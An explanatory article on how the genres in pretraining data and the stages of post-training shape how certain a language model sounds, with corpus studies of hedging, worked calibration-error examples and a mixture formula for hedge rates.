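# How the kinds of text in pretraining data shape how certain a language model sounds

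## What it means for a model to sound certain

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing and then train it further to act as an assistant. The model acquires a habitual way of signalling how sure it is, called its epistemic register. Some answers include a "perhaps" or an "I think", but many include no such hedge. Readers rely on this register when they decide which answers to check, yet it may depend more on the kinds of writing in the training data than on how much the model has learned about the question.

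The date when people first settled New Zealand is fairly well established. An encyclopedia entry might read, "Polynesian voyagers settled New Zealand in the thirteenth century." Somebody on a forum might write, "Pretty sure it was Polynesians in the 1200s, but I'm no historian." In a research article, the same fact might appear as "Radiocarbon dates suggest that Polynesian settlement of New Zealand began in the thirteenth century." All three give the same people and century, but a reader with no other information would be surer of the answer after reading the encyclopedia entry than after reading the forum post, even if the forum writer had just looked it up in the encyclopedia.

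### Register, hedges and boosters

Linguists call the encyclopedia entry, the forum reply and the research article different registers, or genres. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a work on the statistics of noun compounds, defines a text's register by the medium and situation in which it appears. The same content can often be expressed in different registers. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) describes methods that rewrite a text in another register while keeping its meaning, which make sense only if style and content can be separated to some degree.

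Writers use particular words to signal how certain they are. A hedge weakens the writer's commitment to a claim ("may", "I think", "pretty sure"), and a booster strengthens it ("clearly", "I am certain"). An evidential marker indicates where the claim comes from ("according to", "radiocarbon dates suggest"). Its effect depends on the source, so "according to the national archive" adds weight to a claim, while "according to a guy at work" reduces it. A claim with neither hedge nor booster is a plain assertion, like the encyclopedia's sentence about New Zealand.

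Readers tend to take a plain assertion as confident, even though it contains no marker of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gave 25 people 106 trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent. Participants chose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster, and also when it was just "The answer is". When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The sample was small, and the task was a game with hard trivia that people knew little about. Still, the result suggests that a model that habitually makes plain assertions will sound certain even if it doesn't use words like "certainly".

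### Truth, confidence and tone

Suppose a model answers the New Zealand question with "Polynesian voyagers settled New Zealand in the ninth century." Whether this claim is true depends only on the history of New Zealand, and it is false. The model's internal confidence is separate, and one way to estimate it is to ask the same question ten times. If four answers give the ninth century and the other six give various other dates, the model's internal confidence in its answer is about 0.4. Researchers also estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from the activations inside its network. The wording of the answer is a plain assertion and sounds close to certain.

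Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model is well calibrated if about 40% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.4 are right, about 90% of those it gives with confidence 0.9 are right, and so on. A single confident mistake doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about one time in ten at confidence 0.9.

Models can sound certain when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so hedging was only a weak signal of error. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and the request for concision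 may have reduced hedging.

The study also shows that tone is hard to measure. Two raters sorted the answers into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive", and at first they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions, scored again and agreed completely. Under those definitions a plain declarative sentence counted as "qualified", which is why only 2.1% of wrong answers were rated "assertive". Judging by how the trivia players behaved, many of the "qualified" answers would have sounded confident to a reader.

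A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to answer classification questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was weak partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, which left little variation that could track the probabilities.

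### Expected calibration error

The usual number for calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a simple case: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Real confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, so the method groups them into bins of equal width and compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin. The formula is

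$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are correct, and conf is the average confidence across all answers in the bin. The formula weights each bin's gap between acc and conf by the bin's share of the total answers.

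An invented model that answers 100 questions might produce these results with three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, which means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from the top bin, where the model was 90% confident but right 70% of the time. In the lowest bin the model was slightly underconfident, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because the formula takes absolute values.

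ECE also doesn't show whether a model is more confident when it is right. If the invented model, which got 53 of 100 answers right, had given every answer a confidence of 0.53, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often report a second figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5, and the hedging that Sadi and colleagues measured scored 0.56.

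### Why "possible" has no number

ECE is calculated from numerical confidence ("I am 70% sure"), but models mostly write in words. Verbal confidence ("probably", "it is possible that") has to be converted to a number first, and that conversion is less reliable than it seems.

Of the expressions people use for probability, "possible" varies most in meaning. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the numbers that people in 20 studies had attached to 52 expressions. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly from study to study, but "possible" meant distinctly different things to different people. van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, report that readers gave "possible" a median of 38.5%, with a typical range from about 17% to 60%. To study speakers, they showed 255 people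 pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and had them describe, without numbers, the chance of drawing a red one. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, combine the reading and speaking results and give "possible" a range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The lower end matches the readers' figure, but the upper end is far above theirs and presumably comes from the speakers.

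One explanation is that "possible" literally rules out very little. On a common view in semantics, "it is possible that it will rain" is true whenever the probability of rain is above zero, and listeners infer a narrower range by asking why the speaker did not choose a stronger word such as "likely". van Tiel and colleagues found that a model of speakers built on this view predicted their data about as well as one that gives each word a fuzzy typical value. Context also affects interpretation. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

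Other words have clearer meanings. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median is 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule that "very" moves a word half of the remaining distance towards 0 or 100%, so a "likely" at 70% becomes a "very likely" at 85%. But even these words cover a range of probabilities, and Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* for treating them as ranges. They asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound for each phrase and fitted a probability curve to the answers. In English, the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average.

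Language models do not necessarily use expressions of likelihood as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but put "possible" at about 51 on average, against about 37 for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether the numbers people assign to 115 phrases could predict which of a model's answers were wrong. They often could to a degree, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

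Asking for a percentage instead does not solve the problem. In the multiple-choice tests that Terranova and colleagues ran, percentages were the worst calibrated of the signals they compared, and the models tended to give round values such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Models also seldom give a percentage unprompted. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications on the subject and found that 61% of the methods used numbers and 78% obtained the confidence by prompting for it. Most of this literature therefore measures the confidence a model reports when prompted, which may differ a good deal from how certain it sounds otherwise.

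### From raw text to assistant

A base model is the product of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the network to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Nobody marks which sentences are true or which should be hedged. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. The main stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The share of each kind of text is called the data mixture. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with long documents. The team included instructions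 and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training, so a habit of plain assertion in this base model could come from assistant-style text as well as from encyclopedias.

Post-training teaches the base model to answer questions. In the Olmo 3 recipe, it begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of better and worse answers to make answers like the better ones more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Many developers take the scores from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers, and those choices can reflect a preference for confident wording. Training may also affect tone by accident. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues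 adjusted the preference data to encourage concise answers. Hedges add words, so encouraging brevity might reduce them, but this is a guess, and the team did not measure it.

### Which stage sets the default?

Any of these stages could shape how certain a model sounds by default. If most of the pretraining text asserts things plainly, the model might do the same. It might also learn to associate tone with context, so that it answers a quiz-style question in the tone of a quiz answer. Finetuning examples could replace the default tone from pretraining with their writers' tone, and preference tuning could then reward one tone over another.

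The obvious evidence doesn't show whether a model's way of expressing certainty comes from pretraining or finetuning. Ulmer and colleagues found that the hedges and boosters most common in several public text collections also tend to be common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is consistent with an influence from pretraining, but nobody outside the companies knows whether those collections were in the training data, and the same expressions also appear in finetuning data.

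Researchers disagree on whether post-training improves calibration. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models reported higher confidence than their base versions and were worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words or percentages, which they attributed to the tuned models' ability to follow instructions and keep to a format. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, so the results may not conflict. Both groups asked the models for their confidence, so it remains unclear how post-training affects the wording a model uses when it isn't asked.

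To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training more cleanly, researchers can change one stage and hold the other fixed. They can pretrain models on different data mixtures, give them identical post-training, and count the hedges in their answers. They can also follow a single base model through each step of post-training to see where its tone shifts. Open releases such as Olmo 3 allow this because they include the intermediate versions.

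## How hedging differs between kinds of text

The data mixture can affect how certain a model sounds only if the kinds of text in it express certainty differently. Corpus linguists, who count features of language in large collections of text, have found many more hedges in research articles than in textbooks. This supports part of the common belief that academic papers hedge heavily while encyclopedias simply state facts. The best-known figure for Wikipedia is weaker evidence about encyclopedias, since it comes from passages that researchers picked partly because they were likely to be vague.

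### Research articles and textbooks

Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, reports hedge counts from 56 research articles in eight disciplines, totaling about 330,000 words. The articles contained 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 per article, most commonly "may", "would" and "possible". For comparison, past-tense verbs occur about 20 times per 1,000 words in academic prose.

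Marketing articles had the most hedges, at 20.0 per 1,000 words, followed by philosophy (18.5) and applied linguistics (18.0). Biology (13.6) and sociology (13.3) were in the middle, and physics (9.6), mechanical engineering (9.6) and electrical engineering (8.2) had the fewest. The average philosophy article had almost four times as many hedges as the average physics article, but only about twice as many per 1,000 words, because philosophy articles were longer. Hyland argues that scientists hedge less because they often work on well-defined problems and share background knowledge with their readers, while writers in marketing or linguistics can take less for granted and have to argue harder for their interpretations.

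Text with fewer hedges doesn't necessarily have more boosters, which are words like "clearly" that express certainty. Hyland (1998) found in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* that the use of boosters also varies widely between disciplines. Takimoto (2015) found in *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles* that philosophy articles contained many hedges and boosters, while natural science articles contained few of either. If a physics paper sounds certain, that is probably because it states so many claims plainly, without hedges or boosters.

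Hyland compared textbooks with articles in three disciplines and found almost three times as many hedges in the articles. A biology textbook describes protein synthesis as "a process accomplished in two stages", while a biology article concludes, "It therefore seems likely that these genes may contribute" to a mechanism for dividing up chromosomes. When textbook authors hedge, they are often speculating about the future or contrasting a theory that biologists have since dropped ("It was argued that") with what "we now know".

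An article presents new claims to experts who may reject them, while a textbook mostly arranges knowledge that the field has already accepted. The textbook's plain assertions are therefore more likely to be true, which partly justifies its confident tone and makes the difference in hedging hard to attribute to style alone. Isolating style would require comparing how the two genres express the same claim at the same stage of acceptance, and Hyland's counts don't include that comparison.

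### Wikipedia and biomedical papers

Wikipedia seems to hedge more than biomedical papers do, even though it summarises accepted knowledge, as a textbook does. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which teams built programs to detect uncertain sentences. To prepare the data, linguists read biomedical papers and Wikipedia paragraphs and marked every cue, meaning a word or phrase that signals uncertainty in its context. About 23% of the Wikipedia sentences had at least one cue and so counted as uncertain, compared with about 17% of the biomedical sentences.

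However, the organisers did not choose the Wikipedia paragraphs at random. Wikipedia's editors attach a "weasel" tag to passages that seem to say something important but are vague, such as "Some people claim that this results in a better taste". Farkas and colleagues extracted 5,874 paragraphs with these tags from Wikipedia's edit history. They annotated 438 of them, listed the most frequent cue phrases, and then gathered two more sets of paragraphs, one with those phrases and one without. This was a sensible way to get enough examples to train a detector, but it almost certainly inflates the share of uncertain sentences, so the 23% is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. The biomedical texts came from particular journals and research topics and were not selected for their hedges.

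The linguists also marked different things in the two sources. In the biomedical papers they marked words that signal speculation, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely". In Wikipedia they marked weasel words, such as "some people", "widely", "excellent", "clearly" and "obviously". The last two are boosters in the terms used here, so a Wikipedia sentence could count as uncertain because it was too emphatic.

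A smaller comparison avoids the sampling problem. For *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012), Choi, Tan and colleagues drew 100 random sentences from scientific abstracts about genetically modified crops and 100 from US newspaper articles on the same subject. Two annotators labelled them without being told their source. After removing scraping errors and sentences the annotators disagreed on, the team had 153 left.

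| Text | Sentences | Marked uncertain | How researchers chose the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts and papers | 19,544 | about 17% | By journal and research topic |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 20,745 | about 23% | Partly by weasel tags and cue phrases |
| Scientific abstracts on modified crops | 75 | 20% | Random sentences |
| Newspaper articles on modified crops | 78 | 28% | Random sentences |

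The newspapers came out as more hedged, but the difference was about seven sentences and was not statistically significant. The annotators also followed the CoNLL rules, under which "experts say" can count as uncertain. Such vague attribution is probably more common in newspapers than in abstracts.

Older findings on hedging in popular science are mixed. Choi and colleagues cite a small 1986 study by the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock, who compared scientific reports with popular accounts of the same findings and found that the popular accounts left out hedges. They also cite a 1999 corpus study that found hedging to be typical of both popular and professional medical articles.

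The evidence supports about half of the common belief. Research articles do hedge more than textbooks, but about five in six of the biomedical sentences contained no hedging cue, so "academic prose is hedged" is a misleading description of what a model reads. Encyclopedias probably hedge less than research articles, but this is an inference from textbooks, which are a similar genre, and from Wikipedia's rules against unsupported opinion. The CoNLL figures neither confirm nor refute it.

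### Differences within a paper and over time

Certainty varies even within a single article. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model named each article's main result, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. The comparison uses only the roughly 14,000 articles that received all three scores. In six of the journals, including *Agronomy*, *Electronics* and *Healthcare*, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

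The pattern makes sense because authors usually cover the limitations of their work in the discussion. But Thelwall did not compare the scores with human ratings, explaining that the aim was to learn how a language model interprets the text. The model also processed the whole article at once, so it may have rated the discussion as cautious because of the type of section, whatever its wording. All eight journals came from one publisher, MDPI. The finding is best treated as a plausible lead about the texts themselves.

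If the pattern holds, it matters which parts of a paper end up in the training data. Abstracts are often free to read when the full article is behind a paywall. Thelwall warns that a model trained only on the abstract could become overconfident about the finding, but the study did not include training a model to test this.

Hedging can also change within a genre over time. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) found that hedges became significantly less common in research articles in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021. According to Thelwall, they used a program to count hedging words in 2,652 articles and connected the decline with a more promotional style of science writing.

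Promotion may not be the whole explanation, because English itself has been changing. In *Historical patterns for the grammatical marking of stance*, Biber (2004) studied British plays, letters, newspapers and medical articles from 1650 to 1990. Modal verbs such as "may", "must" and "should" became less common in all four, especially in the last 50 years. If that trend continued after 1990, a hedging count that relies on words such as "may" would fall even if scientists were as cautious as ever. In either case, the academic papers in a data mixture will sound somewhat more or less certain depending on when researchers wrote them.

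### Different ways of expressing doubt

Registers differ in both the kind and the number of hedges they use. Biber studies stance, meaning all the ways speakers and writers comment on what they are saying, including how likely it is and how they feel about it. The baseline corpus has 4 to 5 million words from each of four registers: conversation, fiction, news and academic prose. Stance marking is much more common in conversation than in news or academic prose.

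People comment on certainty more often in informal talk, but they express confidence as well as doubt, so frequent stance markers don't mean that they are less certain. Stance markers include "certainly" and "I know" as well as "maybe", and Biber's counts also cover obligation ("must") and desire ("want to"). In the British plays that Biber used to represent older conversation, stance adverbs became more common over three centuries, and most of the increase came from words that express certainty, such as "really" and "obviously".

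Carretero (2002), in *The influence of genre and register on epistemic modality in spoken English*, found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale by counting expressions of certainty and doubt in samples of 5,000 words. Conversations between academics had 147, two court verdicts had 101, a broadcast debate had 82 and four sermons had 57. In the sermons, 40 of the 57 expressed high certainty, often through "will" and "shall". The exact ranking means little with only one sample for each genre, but the counts illustrate that a speaker with religious authority can sound very sure while using few of these expressions, and that colleagues working something out use many.

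When people in conversation comment on how likely something is, they rely on a few verbs, especially "think", "know" and "say", as in "I don't think the coffee is as good". None of these corpora contains forum posts, so the belief that forums are full of first-person doubt is based on their resemblance to conversation. That resemblance is fairly close, since people write forum replies informally and to each other. Biber also cites earlier studies in which personal letters contained even more stance marking than conversation, apparently because people who are physically apart risk less by speaking their minds. The same reason would apply to forums, which suggests that forum text gives a model many examples of "I think" and "I guess", but also of "really" and "obviously".

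News writers prefer to attribute claims to their sources. Over the period that Biber studied, newspapers increasingly used reporting verbs such as "say", "suggest" and "claim", along with phrases such as "is expected to". A reporter who writes that a spokesman "alleged" something can publish a disputed claim without taking responsibility for it. Readers can also infer from the verb how far to trust the claim, since "announced" gives it more weight than "alleged".

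Attribution is important in encyclopedias too, but the available figures cover only attribution to unnamed sources, which editors object to, and not how often Wikipedia attributes a claim to a named source. The Wikipedia cues that Farkas and colleagues list include "experts say", "it is claimed that" and "rumour has it that". Vincze (2013), in *Weasels, Hedges and Peacocks*, built a corpus of Wikipedia articles to classify such expressions more finely. Naming a source can make a claim sound firmer, so a model trained on Wikipedia might learn to use attribution to express confidence as well as doubt.

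In research articles, modal verbs such as "may" and "would" are among the most common hedges, but other hedges vary by field. Scientists and engineers tend to leave themselves out, writing "the data suggest" or "it seems that". A biologist told Hyland that biologists would rather say a relationship is in the data than in their heads. Philosophers, marketing researchers and linguists more often write "I believe" or "we suspect". Both styles weaken a claim, but "the data suggest" implies that anyone looking at the same data would reach the same conclusion.

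Medical articles went further in this direction. By the late twentieth century, most types of stance marker had become less common in them, and Biber found that their authors relied instead on unmodified statements of fact, such as "Omeprazole produced no adverse side effects". This sentence reports the result of one trial, but because it contains no hedge, someone reading it out of context could take it as a general truth about the drug.

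### What a count of hedge words misses

All of these comparisons count hedge words, which are an imperfect guide to how certain a text sounds. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared the number of hedges in sentences about scientific findings with ratings of how certain the sentences were. The correlation was only moderate, with a strength of 0.55, so hedge counts accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. One sentence, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship," clearly expresses uncertainty but contains no hedges.

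A program that matches words against a list will also often count words that aren't hedges, because many hedge words have other uses. "May" can express possibility ("the drug may help"), give permission ("patients may leave") or name a month. "I think" is a hedge in "I think he left at noon", but in "I think it's a bad plan" it introduces an opinion that nobody could check. Carretero excluded opinions of this kind, and also found cases where "I think" made a statement stronger. For example, a defendant cross-examined about his mother's will used it mostly to insist on his version of events.

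Negation causes similar trouble, since "there is no doubt" contains the word "doubt" but expresses certainty. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, point out that a sentence may raise an uncertainty and then deny or resolve it, so the cue is misleading on its own. Their system checks for this by analysing the structure of complex sentences. It classified 80.8% of its test sentences correctly and did better than the language models they compared it with.

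A text can also report other people's uncertainty. A historian who writes "Early scholars suspected that the letter was a forgery" may be sure it was genuine. Ningrum and colleagues therefore distinguish authors' own uncertainty from uncertainty they report from earlier studies. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, note that linguists sometimes treat a citation as a kind of hedge, because it shifts the burden of proof to the cited work. They also cite research showing that scientists often drop the original hedges when they paraphrase one another. A tentative finding can therefore appear many times in the literature as a plain assertion, and a model's training data would contain the confident version more often than the careful one.

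Writers also hedge to be polite. When James Watson and Francis Crick announced the double helix in 1953, they wrote, "We wish to suggest a structure" for DNA, and linguists still disagree about whether they meant to be modest. Hyland argues that an academic hedge can simultaneously state a claim precisely, protect the writer if the claim turns out to be wrong, and show respect for readers who have yet to accept it. Some traditions have fixed expressions for polite hedging, such as the humility formulas of Classical Chinese. In one of the court verdicts Carretero studied, the judge used more hedges when discussing a divorced woman's character and finances than another judge did when reconstructing a traffic accident. Carretero attributes this to tact about a delicate subject.

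Finally, researchers disagree about what counts as a hedge, which can affect the measured rate of hedging as much as genre does. One early estimate, cited by Chen and colleagues, was that 11% of sentences in biomedical abstracts are speculative. The CoNLL annotators marked about 17% in a mixture of abstracts and full papers. In 26 articles on cell and molecular biology, Hyland counted about one hedge for every two or three sentences. Some of the gap could come from sentences with several hedges and from differences between abstracts and full papers, but the definitions also differed. These estimates for biology vary more than the rates for biomedical papers and Wikipedia differ in the CoNLL data.

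Comparisons of hedging between genres are safest when one team applies one definition to every genre, as Hyland did with articles and textbooks. Even then, a program that detects hedges well in one genre may fail in another. Choi and colleagues trained a program on the CoNLL data and found it too inaccurate to use on their abstracts and newspaper articles. The same problem affects counts of hedges in web-scale text collections, such as those that Ulmer and colleagues compared with models' answers, because these collections cover many genres.

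A count of hedges also doesn't show how certain the writer was. A sociologist told Hyland about building "a façade of authority" in print and wanting to sound strong and committed even when uncertain. A plain assertion in that sociologist's article could reflect either confidence or a preferred style, and a model trained on the article would have only the wording to learn from.

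## How next-word prediction turns a mixture of genres into a default

In pretraining, a model learns only from the wording of documents, and it scores best when it predicts that wording accurately. If writers hedge a certain kind of sentence one time in eight, the best prediction is a one-in-eight chance of a hedge. Writers in different genres hedge at different rates, so the prediction depends on which genre the text so far resembles and on how common each genre is in the training data.

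### Why the model copies frequencies

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is small if the model rated that token as likely and very large if it rated it as almost impossible.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 sentences that begin "The fire", and the next word is "probably" in 125 of them and "started" in the other 875. If the model gives "probably" a probability of q and "started" the rest, its average loss is

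$$L(q) = -0.125\,\ln q \;-\; 0.875\,\ln(1-q)$$

With q at 0.05 the loss is 0.419, and with q at 0.25 it is 0.425. The loss is lowest, at 0.377, when q is 0.125, which is exactly how often the writers hedged. The same holds for any number of possible next words, because cross-entropy is the sum of two terms:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p stands for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities. The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The divergence D measures the mismatch between p and q, and it is zero only when they are identical. Neither term depends on whether the writers were right about the fire.

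Most long passages occur only once, so the model has to estimate hedging rates from similar passages, and it could get them wrong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect fairly good estimates. If a model were 70% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its loss, and they argue that pretraining should find adjustments that are easy to learn. They prove that, for any way of sorting a model's outputs into classes, the model is calibrated on those classes exactly when no adjustment of a corresponding kind would lower its loss. Their claim that pretraining finds the easy adjustments is an assumption with partial theoretical support.

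Their experiments fit the theory. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. On four question sets, base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models were not.

"Hedged" and "unhedged" are also classes, so the theory suggests that a base model should hedge about as often as writers in its training data do in similar contexts. This is an inference, since Nakkiran and colleagues tested meaning, not tone. If it is right, the same objective can produce a model whose answers are well calibrated but whose wording is not. For instance, the model in the New Zealand example could be well calibrated and still state every date without hedging, because most writers state dates that way.

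A model's wording also depends on how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word as often as its probability implies, so "probably" would appear in 12.5% of the sentences about the fire. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the rate to 2%. If it always picks the most likely word, "probably" never appears. The effect is less regular in practice because real sentences offer several places for a hedge, but low temperatures should make a model sound more certain than its training data wherever a plain assertion is more likely than a hedge.

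### The mixture formula

Call the hedge h, the context c and the genre g. The chance of a hedge is then

$$P(h \mid c) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid c)\,P(h \mid g, c)$$

P(g | c) is the probability that the context comes from genre g, and P(h | g, c) is how often writers in that genre hedge in that context. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the same sum for any next token, with Wikipedia and Reddit as the two sources. The formula describes frequencies in the data, so it applies even if the model has no internal list of genres. A model that predicts well has to approximate those frequencies somehow.

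Here is an invented example. Suppose that writers hedge 5% of claims in encyclopedic text, 25% in forum text and 20% in academic text. With genre weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of a hedge is 0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 25% + 0.10 × 20%, which comes to 12.5%. Changing only the weights gives the other rows of this table:

| Invented context | Encyclopedic | Forum | Academic | Chance of a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
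| Gives no clue to genre | 60% | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Reads like a forum | 10% | 85% | 5% | 22.75% |
| Reads like an encyclopedia | 95% | 3% | 2% | 5.9% |

The forum-like prompt produces almost four times as many hedges as the encyclopedia-like one. The model's knowledge and the hedging rate within each genre are the same in all three rows.

The prompt changes the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each genre's share of the data by how often such a prompt occurs in that genre. Suppose a casually worded question is 17 times as common in forum text, and three times as common in academic text, as it is in encyclopedic text. Multiplying the encyclopedic, forum and academic shares of 60, 30 and 10 by 1, 17 and 3 gives 60, 510 and 30. Dividing by their total, 600, gives the 10%, 85% and 5% in the second row.

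Castillo and colleagues describe how a few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt could put a model into a "Reddit mode". They use this example to illustrate the formula and to motivate a model that takes style instructions through a separate channel. If prompts do have this effect, users partly set the model's tone by writing casually or formally, often without intending to.

### Whose doubt the model learns

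The hedging rate in the formula also depends on the subject. Writers hedge more about why Bronze Age cities collapsed than about the date of the first Moon landing, and a model that predicts text well will learn this pattern. Its hedges can therefore indicate which claims are doubtful. But they reflect the doubts of the people who wrote the training data, which may not match the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

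A model's lack of knowledge and the hedging in its training data might well coincide for some obscure facts. If few records of a medieval battle survive, historians will write "perhaps 2,000 men" and the training data will mention the battle only a few times. The model will then have learned little about the battle, and most of the text it learned from will have been hedged.

Some obscure facts are easy to look up. An encyclopedia states the population of a small village without hedging because the writer copied it from a census. The model may have seen that figure once and retained almost nothing, but it has seen thousands of similar sentences about other villages, nearly all of them plain assertions. It will therefore most likely state a wrong number confidently. A model can also sound less certain than its knowledge warrants. It may recall a debate in detail but hedge because every participant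 did, or hedge a correction because people on forums correct each other politely.

People also tend not to write about what they don't know. A forum user who doesn't know the answer usually scrolls past, and an encyclopedia editor who can't find a date leaves it out. As a result, "I don't know" is presumably rarer in the data than not knowing is among people, and next-word prediction doesn't directly train a model to correct for this.

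### Certainty markers in prompts

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, gave early evidence that models pick up how people use expressions of certainty, as distinct from what the expressions mean. They inserted 50 such expressions, one at a time, between a trivia question and the model's answer. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and the model would supply the next words. The questions came from four sets, three with 200 questions each and one with 53 about capital cities.

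GPT-3 answered questions less accurately after phrases expressing certainty than after phrases expressing doubt, even though people who say they're certain are more often right. Its accuracy averaged 40% after boosters and other strengtheners, and 47% after hedges and other weakeners. On one set of questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Much of the gap came from verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "know" and "realize". On questions about capitals, the model scored only 14% after "We realize it's", but 100% after many other phrases.

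Four of the five other models that Zhou and colleagues tested also scored higher after hedges than after boosters. The gap was smaller in the strongest model, GPT-4, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after boosters. The smallest model did slightly better after boosters, though it got more than 90% of the questions wrong either way.

To explain this, they counted markers in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Hedges were about twice as common in answers (436 per million words) as in questions (222), while boosters were more common in questions (280) than in answers (104). A prompt containing "I'm certain" might therefore resemble a post by someone asking a question, which would make a correct answer less likely to come next. In the mixture formula, the marker would shift weight from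 answers to questions.

The counts support the claim about hedges better than the claim about boosters. The phrase "I know" accounts for 245 of the 280 boosters per million words in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Other boosters, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be", occur about 35 times per million words in both. People asking for help presumably write "I know" to say what they already understand, as in "I know how to open the file, but". Hedges are still more than twice as common in answers than in questions when "I think" is excluded.

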